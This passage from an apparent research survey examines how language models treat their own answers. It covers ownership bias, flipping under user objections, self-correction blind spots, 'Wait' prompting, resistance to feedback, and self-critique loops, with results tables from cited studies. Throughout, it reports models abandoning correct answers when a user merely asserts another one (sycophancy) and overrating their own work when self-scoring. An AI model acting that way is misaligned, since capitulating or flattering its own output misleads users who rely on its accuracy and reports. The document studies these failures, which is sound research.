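Kumaran and colleagues tested two simpler explanations, that the model just copies whatever answer it sees and that text in the conversation outweighs knowledge from training. To test the first, they asked the model to pick the even number from a pair and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It changed 74.5% of these false answers, compared with 8.8% of the answers it had really given, so a model doesn't keep every answer that appears in its own turn, at least when the error is obvious. To test the second, they used fictitious cities and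 listed their latitudes in the conversation, and the effect was about as large as with real cities.

Ownership bias can raise a model's confidence in a wrong option inserted in the assistant turn, yet still leave that confidence too low for the model to keep the answer when it can choose freely.

### The weight of a contradiction

The same models gave way easily to contradictory advice. The table shows how often four of them changed their first answer after the adviser contradicted it.

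| Model | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

GPT-4o shows most clearly the tendencies to keep an answer it can see and to give way when contradicted. Without advice, it changed 0.7% of its answers when they were visible and 35.2% when they were hidden. After being contradicted, it changed most of its answers whether or not it could see them.

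To judge whether such changes are excessive, Kumaran and colleagues compared them with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. If a model has confidence *p* in its answer, and an adviser who is right with probability *q* picks the other of two options, the new confidence should be

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*]

Suppose a model is 75% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' theorem, the model's confidence should fall to (0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7), or about 56%. That is a drop of 19 points, and the model should keep its answer. When Gemma 3 12B's first answer was hidden, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as the theorem implies. At that rate, the model in this example would lose 48 points, drop to 27% and switch answers.

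Advice that agreed with Gemma moved it only about 1.1 times as far as it should have, so the model overreacted mostly to contradiction. Contradiction from an adviser with 50% accuracy should change nothing, because the adviser's choice between two options is no better than a coin toss. But Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. It still overreacted when its first answer was in view. After the researchers corrected for the boost from seeing that answer, contradictory advice had twice the weight it should have had.

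### When the user disagrees

In those experiments, the user only passed on another model's contradiction, whereas in *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) the user made the objection. Kim and Khashabi gave eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and three Llama models, multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, logic and medicine. For each model, they selected questions that another model had answered differently. About half the first answers were correct, and whenever the first answer was wrong, the other model's answer was right.

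The model then saw the competing answer in one of several forms. In the comparison condition, the researchers put both answers, with their reasoning, in a new message and asked which was more accurate. In the conversational conditions, the first answer stayed in the assistant turn and the user replied with the competing one. The table gives the average percentage of first answers that the models dropped for the competing one.

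| How the competing answer appeared | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with reasoning | 31.1 | 55.7 |
| User's reply, with full reasoning | 45.2 | 66.4 |
| User's reply, answer only, in formal wording | 16.4 | 31.7 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is …" | 42.5 | 64.5 |
| "The answer should be …" | 75.7 | 92.9 |

The first two rows contain the same competing argument, but every model except GPT-4o mini kept fewer of its first answers in the conversation than in the side-by-side comparison. The objection therefore had more influence than any protection the answer gained from being in the assistant turn, although the order of the texts and the wording of the request also differed.

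Models responded to the quality of the arguments. Every model dropped wrong answers more often than right ones, whatever the form of the objection, and in a sample graded by another model, the successful objections tended to have better reasoning than the unsuccessful ones. But the bare assertion "The answer should be …" was more effective than a full argument and overturned three-quarters of the right answers. The formal version with no reasoning overturned far fewer, although it proposed the same answer. It was worded as a request to assess the answer and take the model's earlier analysis into account, which may have made the objection look less like an instruction.

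Kim and Khashabi score each form by subtracting the share of right answers the model dropped from the share of wrong answers it dropped. Side-by-side comparison scored highest, at 24.6 points, while "The answer should be …" scored 17.1. They call this difference a net gain in accuracy, but only about half the first answers were wrong, so the gain would be about half as large. Users would see that gain only if they proposed the right answer whenever the model was wrong.

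### Sycophancy and ownership

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues argue that sycophancy would have produced the opposite of their result, since it should make a model more confident in the user's answers than in its own. Their prompt is a weak test of this. The user's message contains an answer, but the user never endorses it, and the words "multiple-choice question (with answer)" could introduce a textbook exercise. In Kim and Khashabi's experiments, the user said what the answer should be. A model could discount an answer that merely appears in the user's message and still defer to a user who insists on one.

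Telling a model that it wrote an objection can even make the objection more persuasive to it. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong options on MMLU questions. In a new conversation, each model answered the question and, if it was right, read its own argument for a wrong option. One version of the prompt gave no source for the argument, while the other said the model had produced it in an earlier session when asked the same question.

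The models dropped 48.7% of their right answers after the unattributed arguments, even though no user expressed any disagreement. The note about authorship raised this to 55.7%. The share rose for all seven models, from an increase of 0.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B, which already changed 97.3% of its answers, to 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B. For GPT-5.1, it rose from 23.4% to 30.4%.

Part of this increase may be reasonable. The note implies that the model reached a different conclusion when it first considered the question, which would be a sign that its current answer is unreliable. The implication is false, because the model wrote the argument under instruction, but it couldn't have known that. The experiment also didn't test attributing the argument to another source, so any named source might have had a similar effect. Still, the result shows why ownership doesn't make models stubborn in general.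 A model can favour whichever text is labelled as its own, even if that text contradicts its current answer.

### What "are you sure?" asks

When a user asks a model how likely its answer is to be right, the conversation usually contains only that answer, in the model's own turn, and no case against it. An objection adds a reason for doubt and often a competing answer, which models weigh too heavily. A model can therefore report 95% confidence in an answer and abandon it in its next reply when the user objects. For Gemma 3 12B, seeing its first answer raised its confidence by 21 points, while contradictory advice lowered it by about 48 points compared with no advice.

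The way models express confidence may add to the mismatch. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the probabilities a model assigns to its answers follow the evidence and whether those answers are correct, while the confidence it states in words follows how ready it is to commit. An answer already in the assistant turn looks like a commitment, which would fit the larger ownership gaps for stated confidence on multiple-choice MMLU. On GSM8K, however, the gap was largest with P(True).

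"Are you sure?" is literally a question about confidence, but people often ask it when they suspect a mistake. A model's reply therefore depends on how strongly it takes the question as a hint that its answer is wrong. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the bare question changed 4% to 11% of answers, and an explicit false claim from the user changed 15% to 34%. Much of a challenge's effect seems to come from the answer the user proposes. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that almost all of it does on questions with short factual answers. Challenges without a proposed answer still made models drop correct answers, but did not lead them to fix wrong ones.

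Questioning every answer can therefore make a model less accurate. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters replaced about 42% of their right answers with wrong ones after a scripted objection and repaired only about 13% of their wrong answers. If a model is right with probability *p*, such objections raise its accuracy only when

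0.13 × (1 − *p*) > 0.42 × *p*

which requires *p* to be below about 0.24. A model that gets more than a quarter of its answers right would lose more than it gained. Larger models may do better, and the effect of a particular objection varies. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a follow-up with eight models and several paraphrases of each objection, one earlier difference between types of objection in the small Llama model turned out to depend on the exact wording.

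A change of answer is also weaker evidence of a mistake than it seems. Suppose a user has good reason to think that a model's answer is 90% likely to be right, and writes "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" without knowing anything about the subject. If the model gives way at the average rates found by Kim and Khashabi, the probability that its first answer was right is still

(0.9 × 0.425) / (0.9 × 0.425 + 0.1 × 0.645) ≈ 0.86

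The retraction lowered the probability that the first answer was right by only 4 points, because the model would often have retracted a right answer too. An uninformed user might learn even less from a retraction, since in the experiment the proposed answer was always correct when the first one was wrong. If the model stands by its answer, the user has similar reason for caution, because the model can see its own answer when it judges it.

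The length allowed for a model's reply also affects whether it keeps its answer. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), models answered with a single letter, and the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could then write up to 96, 256 or 1,024 tokens before giving a final letter. Even with the longest limit, Qwen3-4B sometimes ran out of space. It abandoned 38.7% of its right answers when the limit cut off its reply, compared with 12.4% when it finished. Harder questions probably led to longer replies, so the cut-off may not explain the whole difference. But a user who asks "are you sure?" and demands a one-word reply may get a reaction to the doubt rather than a rechecked answer.

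## Correcting errors and accepting fixes in one's own text

People mostly want ratings and confidence to help them decide what needs fixing. A more direct test of self-review is to give a model a text with a known error and see whether the model corrects it. The results seem to conflict. Many models correct a mistake in a user's message but leave the same mistake in their own turn. In another experiment, however, models accepted corrections to their own drafts about as readily as other models did.

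### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025, since revised), Tsui put the same wrong answer in two places. In the printed example, the question is "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and the wrong answer is "The answer is 3." In one condition, the wrong answer begins the model's own reply, which the model can continue. In the other, it follows the question in the user's message, and the model writes a reply. The model adds nothing to its "own" wrong answer, but when the answer is in the user's message, it replies that 1 + 1 is 2. Tsui calls this difference the self-correction blind spot.

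The errors come from three datasets. The simplest has 286 questions that need no reasoning, such as which letter comes after A. The second has 1,313 solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K, into which GPT-4.1 introduced one mistake each. The third has 448 solutions in which a language model had made a genuine mistake, though not the model under test. To measure the blind spot, Tsui compares how often a model reaches the right answer in the two conditions:

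blind spot = 1 − *P*<sub>own</sub> / *P*<sub>user</sub>

*P*<sub>own</sub> is the share of correct final answers when the error is in the model's own turn, and *P*<sub>user</sub> is the share when it is in the user's message. On the school mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the correct answer in 65.5% of cases after an error in its own turn and 97.4% after one in the user's message. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 33%.

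Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be large even when few extra errors go uncorrected. On the third dataset, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rates were 8.0% and 38.2%, which gives a blind spot of 79% from a difference of 30 percentage points. On the simple questions, Sonnet 4's rates were 42.7% and 99.7%, which gives a smaller blind spot of 57% from a larger difference of 57 points.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models that don't reason at length before answering. The table gives their average percentage of correct final answers in each condition, including a third in which Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

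| Dataset | Error in user's message | Error in own turn | Own turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School mathematics | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Genuine errors by another model | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Results varied widely between models. On the simple questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while two Qwen3 models corrected 0.4%. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Tsui couldn't test most other commercial models because their makers don't let outsiders write the start of a reply.

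### When nobody asks for a check

The two conditions differ in more than who seems to have written the error. When a user sends a question with a wrong answer attached, the model has to reply, and the obvious reply is to answer the question. Only the final answer is scored, so a model that ignores the user's mistake and solves the problem from scratch counts as having corrected it. When the error is in the model's own turn, the question already has an answer and nobody has asked the model to check it, so a model that has learned to stop after answering will stop. This may be why Sonnet 4 had its largest blind spot on the simplest questions, where the inserted sentence is already a complete reply.

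Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the speaker from the position in the conversation, and limits the claims to "conversational role rather than authorship". The blind spot therefore measures how often a model fails to interrupt itself. A model might do much better in same-session review, where the user asks for a check.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's written reasoning and told the model to audit its work. In the other conditions, they gave the same instruction but also repeated the claim outside the reasoning, for example in a user message or in a memory note within the system message. They counted how often the model explicitly named and rejected the claim. The table gives the percentages for five of their twelve combinations of model and task, each with 30 cases.

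| Model and task | Only in own reasoning | Repeated in user message | Repeated in memory note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0.0 | 60.0 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0.0 | 93.3 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 76.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

The increase was statistically significant in ten of the twelve combinations. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B was one of the two exceptions. Asking for a check is therefore not enough to remove the difference.

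But the repetition also helps the model find the error, because the researchers repeat only the false claim, which singles it out from the rest of the reasoning. In a control with Qwen2.5-72B, they repeated the claim inside brackets or tags that didn't assign it to any speaker. They attribute part of the improvement to singling out the claim and part to the speaker label. Repeating the claim in the model's own turn would have been a closer comparison.

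The two studies also count different things. Chen, Su and colleagues found that models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim, and that repeating the claim exposed more errors but did not make the final answers more accurate. Tsui would count a right answer reached this way as a correction. That is fine for a user who relies only on the result, but the error remains for anyone who reuses the intermediate step.

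### "Wait" and the habit of continuing

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The error remains in the assistant turn, so its being there doesn't prevent a correction once the model continues and starts checking what it wrote. The models could evidently correct most of these errors but didn't do so without the added word.

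All the answers in the three datasets are wrong, so these scores can't show how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a right answer. That is a real risk, since models often abandon right answers when a user objects. A prompt that made a model change every answer might look very effective on a test of only wrong answers.

Reasoning models, which train on long worked solutions that include false starts, have little or no blind spot. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on such solutions answered school mathematics problems correctly in 91.6% of cases when the error was in its own turn and 88.9% when it was in the user's message. Qwen3 models allow a closer comparison because users can switch their reasoning on and off. After an error in its own turn, Qwen3-14B answered correctly in an average of 11.7% of cases across the three datasets with reasoning off and 84.3% with it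 on. With reasoning off but "Wait" added, it reached 86.8%. The 64.5% average therefore doesn't describe models that reason first.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data with few examples of self-correction. In five widely used sets of ordinary instruction data, the median example had no correction markers such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two sets of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Some of this difference must come from length, because reasoning models write much more per question.

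Better evidence comes from retraining a model. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included self-correction, and its blind spot fell by 76%. On school mathematics, the share of errors it corrected in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while the share it corrected in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. Both changes shrink the blind spot, but most of the reduction came from the model correcting more of its own errors. Over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of self-correction.

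Tsui also looked for the effect of the speaker inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Tsui took the average activations for errors in the model's turn and subtracted those for errors in the user's message, which gave a vector for the change of speaker, much like the self-index that Li and colleagues found. Subtracting three times this vector in one layer of Llama raised its correction rate on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. This closed a little over a third of the gap to the 65.2% that Llama achieved when the errors were in the user's message. At a higher strength, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new assistant reply before it corrected the error, as if its own text were a message to answer.

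"Wait" improved correction in both models but hardly moved the activations along this vector. There seem to be at least two ways to get a model to correct itself. One is to change whose words the error appears to be, and the other is to make the model reconsider the words regardless of who wrote them. The evidence for the first is good for these two small models, but we can infer little from it about larger ones.

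### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose that a model can't correct its own error if the error's effect on its internal state grows as it writes. They describe this growth with a product of matrices:

*F* = *J*<sub>1</sub> × *J*<sub>2</sub> × … × *J*<sub>*T*</sub>

Each *J* describes how a small change in the model's state at one token alters its state at the next, and *F* describes the combined effect over *T* tokens. The spectral radius *ρ* of *F* is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If *ρ* is 0.5, applying *F* repeatedly shrinks any disturbance toward zero, while if *ρ* is 2, disturbances in at least one direction double each time. According to the theory, a model has a blind spot exactly when *ρ* is at least 1. The blind spot doesn't cover errors in the user's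 message because they enter as fixed text rather than as disturbances to the model's state.

The theory assumes that the change from one token to the next has an upper limit and that *F* has a single largest eigenvalue. It also assumes that the state at each token equals the state at the previous token plus an update. That last assumption is doubtful for a transformer, the standard design for language models, because a transformer adds updates from layer to layer within one token and gets information from earlier tokens through a separate mechanism called attention. The explanation also fits Tsui's experiment badly, because the experimenter inserted both errors as ready-made text, so neither was a disturbance that arose while the model was writing.

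The treatment of "Wait" has a more serious problem. Petrova and Vejsiu say that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction if its effect on the model's state, *κ*, exceeds a threshold:

*κ* > (1 − *ρ*) / (1 + *ρ*)

Petrova and Vejsiu measured a *ρ* of 1.31 for Llama-3-8B, which makes the threshold −0.13. Even a word with no effect would pass, although the theory predicts that this model has a blind spot. They concede that the threshold is meaningless when *ρ* is 1 or more. To explain the success of "Wait", they use a *ρ* of 0.95, where the threshold is 0.026 and the measured *κ* of 0.243 easily exceeds it. But at 0.95 the theory predicts no blind spot, so there would be nothing for "Wait" to correct. In their proof, they also derive that *κ* must be below the threshold but then conclude that it must be above.

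Their measurements follow the expected pattern. The two ordinary chat models had *ρ* values of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots above 60%, while two reasoning models had *ρ* values of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots below 10%. But almost any property that differs between ordinary and reasoning models would separate these four. Petrova and Vejsiu also report that their predictions match the measured rates to within 3.2%. The theorem predicts only whether a model has a blind spot, not how large it is, so this figure describes how well a straight line fits the data. Tsui's account has stronger support because retraining a model on corrections directly changed the blind spot.

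### Errors the model did not make

None of the errors behind the 64.5% average came from the model under test. This could bias the result in either direction. A model might notice a mistake more easily because it would never have made it, which would make self-correction look better than it is. But if a model can easily recognise these mistakes in a user's message, the blind spot may look larger than it would for the subtler mistakes the model makes itself.

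Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, used text that was closer to a model's own. They had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem. A large Llama model then changed one detail, such as a number or an operation, and the original model continued from there as though it had written the whole opening. In a second version, all seven models continued the same altered openings, written by the large Llama model. The table gives the percentage of right answers on GSM8K.

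| Model | No error | Error in its own opening | Error in Llama's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

Every model recovered from some errors. In one problem about a worker's overtime, the altered opening used a rate of 1.5 times normal pay instead of 1.2, and Llama 3.3 pointed out the discrepancy and recalculated. Models corrected other errors without mentioning them. For example, after an opening that wrongly subtracted one weight from another, Gemma wrote the correct sum.

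Silver and colleagues conclude that models may be better at self-correction than much of the literature suggests, but their numbers are not very different from Tsui's. On school mathematics, Tsui found that Llama 3.3 corrected 27.5% of errors in its own turn and Qwen 2.5 72B corrected 58.0%. The corresponding figures from Silver and colleagues are 43.1% and 41.8%. Both studies find that models correct some errors unprompted and miss many. Silver and colleagues never put the errors in a user's message, so we can't tell from their results whether the models would have done better there.

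They do suggest that familiar style made little difference to correction in most of these models, since six of the seven did about equally well after their own openings and after Llama's. The exception, QwQ, recovered much less often after Llama's openings, apparently because it didn't switch to its usual self-checking style. But even in a model's own opening, the error came from another model, and the researchers acknowledge that such errors may be artificially easy to correct.

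Tsui also tested three small models on mistakes they had actually made and left uncorrected. When the same mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. Tsui treats this as the minimum share of errors the models knew enough to catch. Some of these successes may be luck, because a model sometimes gets a problem right on a second attempt without recognizing what went wrong.

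These models therefore failed to fix about nine in ten of their own mistakes even when the mistakes appeared to be a user's. The problems were harder than most in the main test, but that doesn't fully explain the failures. Even without the olympiad-level problems in the larger collection, Llama-3.1-8B fixed only 12.4% of its own mistakes, compared with 65.2% of the mistakes inserted into school mathematics solutions. A model mostly makes mistakes where its knowledge or reasoning is weak, and the same weakness makes them hard to spot.

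This difficulty may be worse for stronger models. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggests that the errors a strong model still makes are deeper and harder to repair. Models may therefore leave genuine errors uncorrected more because they can't fix them than because they see the text as their own, and the 64.5% average is a poor estimate of how many errors a model would catch if it saw its work as someone else's. Tsui likewise says that the figure doesn't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

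### Accepting a valid fix

Guey and Bougault removed the need to find the error. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters or including a certain word. They had a model write drafts and used the program to select those that broke at least one requirement. They then generated small edits and used the program to find one for each draft that fixed a broken requirement without breaking another.

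The author then accepted or rejected the edit in its original conversation, and a fresh model from another family did so in a new one. Neither knew that the program had approved the edit. The measure is

gap = author's rejection rate − fresh model's rejection rate

A positive gap would mean that authors defend their drafts, because they reject valid fixes more often than an outsider does. (In one passage, Guey and Bougault describe a positive gap as the author treating its own work more harshly, but an author that rejects a valid fix leaves its draft as it was.)

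In the largest of three experiments, with 85 drafts, models that had written the drafts rejected 15.3% of valid fixes, while fresh models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). Because the interval includes zero, the difference may be due to chance.

Guey and Bougault call all three experiments pilots. In the first, the same model saw each draft twice, labeled once as "a draft you wrote" and once as another model's. It accepted 44.3% of valid fixes with the first label and 43.5% with the second. The comparison covered only 11 drafts. Because the model saw several similar fixes for each draft, the reason it gave for about half its rejections was that another edit had already dealt with the problem. The second pilot compared the models that had written the drafts with fresh models, and used one fix per draft. Across 27 drafts, both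 accepted 84.0%, with an uncertainty of 13.6 points either way. The third had the same design but used four model families instead of two.

The choice of fresh models makes the third result hard to interpret, as the figures by author show.

| Author | Drafts | Author rejected | Fresh models rejected | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 |
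| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 |

All four authors rejected about 15% of the fixes, while the rate for fresh comparison models ranged from 9% to 44%, so the gaps differ mostly because some comparison models were stricter. A strict comparison model can also hide defensiveness. Suppose an author would reject 10% of fixes in a new conversation but rejects 15% in its own. If a stricter model rejects 20% of the same fixes, the gap is −5 points, even though authorship raised the author's rejection rate by 5 points.

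The sample is also small. Guey and Bougault say they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points, so they describe self-preference as weak or absent and don't claim to have disproved it. They chose mid-tier models because the strongest models break too few of IFEval's requirements to provide enough drafts. Their result may not hold for the strongest models, or for revisions to an argument or style, where a model has more room to prefer its own version.

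The models also saw only valid fixes, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove good judgement. Guey and Bougault had hoped to include harmful edits in the first pilot, but none of their small edits broke another requirement.

When authors did reject a valid fix, they almost always pointed out a specific flaw. Another model classified 38 of the 39 rejections this way and the other as a preference for the original. One author complained that an edit added the required name to a limerick but ruined its rhyme scheme. Such an objection can be correct, because the program that approved the edit doesn't check rhyme. But a model's stated reason may not be what caused its decision, and a defensive author could also find flaws to justify rejecting a fix. The researchers classified only the authors' reasons, so we don't know whether fresh models gave similar ones.

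### Feedback that does not lead to a correction

A model may accept that its answer is wrong and still fail to correct it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models nearly ideal feedback on problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answers and, for some tasks, full solutions. It explained each mistake without revealing the answer. The tested model then tried again, for up to ten rounds, and could see all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

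Accuracy rose quickly in the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below the researchers' estimate of what the models could have reached by using all the feedback. Even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below that level on AIME competition problems and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA science questions. An analysis attributed most of the remaining errors by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to a failure to use the feedback, and only a minority to poor feedback.

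The clearest evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where models often returned to the same one or two options after learning that they were wrong. With four options, a model that never repeated a rejected answer would be right by its fourth attempt at the latest. Detailed explanations helped much more than simply saying the answer was wrong. On AIME, they raised Llama 4 Maverick's final accuracy by 26.7 points, to 73.3%.

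The experiment doesn't test whether this resistance comes from attachment to one's own answer, although it looks that way. The models only revised their own attempts, and they might have had just as much trouble repairing another model's solution with the same feedback. Some failures clearly have other causes. No model scored above 20% on a multiplication task that applied unfamiliar rules to ordinary numbers, probably because the calculation was hard to carry out. In the June 2025 version, Jiang and colleagues also report that neither the models' confidence nor the familiarity of the subject explained the resistance.

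Their models resisted feedback, while those in the study by Kim and Khashabi gave up right answers when a user merely asserted another one. The two findings are compatible because a model can be too ready to agree with a user and still be unable to find the right answer itself. It can copy an answer that the user proposes, but if the feedback withholds the answer, it has to produce a new one.

### Finding an error and judging a fix

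To correct an error, a model has to notice that something is wrong, locate it, write a better version and accept it. The experiments differ in which of these steps they do for the model. Tsui does none of them and doesn't ask the model to check for errors. Chen, Su and colleagues ask for a check and, in the conditions where models do well, also repeat the faulty claim. Jiang and colleagues explain the mistake but leave the repair to the model. Guey and Bougault also supply the repair, so the model only has to decide whether to accept it.

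The function `last_items` from the first section shows how much easier that last decision can be. To find the bug without help, a reviewer has to think of the case *n* = 0. Suppose someone instead proposes this replacement for its last line:

```python
return items[-n:] if n > 0 else []
```

The new condition shows the reviewer which case to check. The reviewer only has to work out what the old line returns when *n* is 0 to see that the fix is right.

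*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares how often models repair faulty responses with and without a user's comment on the problem. On realistic examples, the comment raised a large model's repair rate from 70% to 89% and a small model's from 26% to 53%. On examples with deliberately inserted faults, it raised the small model's rate from 42.7% to 77.9%. Some failures to repair a response are therefore failures to find the fault. These tests don't vary the apparent author, so they can't show whether a model would find more faults in text attributed to someone else.

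If attribution mainly affects the search for errors, the conflicting results are consistent. Suppose a model finds a certain kind of bug 80% of the time in a user's message and 30% of the time in its own turn, but accepts 85% of valid fixes in both cases. An experiment that plants bugs will show a large bias, and one that supplies fixes will show none. The code ratings collected by Khullar and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, because a model rating a patch has to find the fault itself before it can lower the score.

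This explanation is plausible, but the studies also differ in ways that could produce the same pattern. Tsui used mathematics and simple questions, and compared a model with itself. Guey and Bougault used formal requirements for written text, and compared the model with other models. The most important difference is that Guey and Bougault asked a direct question, while Tsui tested whether the model would point out errors unprompted. Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both studies and showed a large blind spot in one and no sign of defensiveness in the other, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation.

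One experiment could test whether attribution affects only a model's search for errors, and not its judgment of proposed fixes. The model would write drafts, and a program would identify the faulty ones. The same model would then see each draft both in its original conversation and in a new one. In each setting, it would look for any error in half the trials and judge a proposed fix, sometimes a harmful one, in the other half. If the hypothesis is right, the model should miss more errors in the original conversation but accept valid fixes and reject harmful ones at the same rates in both.

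## What happens when a model critiques and revises its own work

In many writing tools and agents, a model writes a draft, criticises it, revises it, and then decides whether to stop or repeat the cycle. Every step after the first depends on the model's own judgement, so leniency toward its own text could make the result worse at several points.

### Where leniency can enter the loop

Suppose a model has written the buggy `last_items` function, and a program asks it to critique each version and score it out of 10. The program stops once the score reaches 8. A lenient model might overlook the case *n* = 0 in its critique, and the revision would then fix nothing important. Or it might give the first version an 8 when it would have given the same function a 6 if someone else had written it. The program would then stop before any revision.

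Some loops also keep a revision only if the model scores it above the previous version. The model could then add a comment and a clearer variable name, and raise its score from 6 to 9 without fixing the bug. A developer reading the log would think the code was steadily improving.

But none of these outcomes alone proves favouritism, since a model that can't find the bug would do the same with a stranger's code.

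### Early failures of self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had four models answer questions, review their answers and answer again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after two rounds of review, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and everyday reasoning (CommonSenseQA).

| Model | GSM8K, first answer | GSM8K, after two rounds | CommonSenseQA, first answer | CommonSenseQA, after two rounds |
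|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 36.5 |

Earlier studies had reported gains from self-revision, but some used the correct answers to stop the model from revising once it was right. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without it, GPT-3.5 changed right mathematics answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. Leniency toward its own work would not produce this result, because a model that stuck with its first answers would have kept its original score.

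The wording of the review prompt had no consistent effect either. After one round of review, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 lost less accuracy on mathematics problems when the prompt used "your answer" than when it used "this answer". On CommonSenseQA, they lost as much or more with "your answer". The prompts also differed in other ways, so this is only a rough test of how telling a model that an answer is its own affects its review.

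A year later, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field and found no convincing case of a model improving its answers on general tasks with feedback it produced through prompting alone. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code, and after large-scale fine-tuning. It also worked on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answers split into parts the model can check separately. The survey identified the critique as the main bottleneck. These findings predate today's reasoning models, which have little or no self-correction blind spot in Tsui's tests.

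### Ten rounds of rising scores

Biased critiques could explain why the loop fails. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, were the first to measure this across several tasks and languages. They call the tendency self-bias and describe it with two statistics. The first is the average difference between the model's scores and the true quality:

bias = (1/*n*) Σ (*s*<sub>*i*</sub> − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>)

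Here *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the score the model is expected to give its *i*-th output, *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is that output's quality as measured by people or a fixed test, and *n* is the number of outputs. A positive value means the model overrates its own work. It could overrate everyone else's work equally, so this statistic doesn't separate self-preference from general leniency.

An average of zero can also hide a lopsided pattern. Suppose a model overrates one text by 3 points and underrates three others by 1 point each. The bias is zero, but the errors are not symmetric. The second statistic, distance skewness, detects this. With *x*<sub>*i*</sub> = *s*<sub>*i*</sub> − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>, and measured around zero, it is

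dSkew = 1 − Σ |*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*<sub>*j*</sub>| / Σ |*x*<sub>*i*</sub> + *x*<sub>*j*</sub>|

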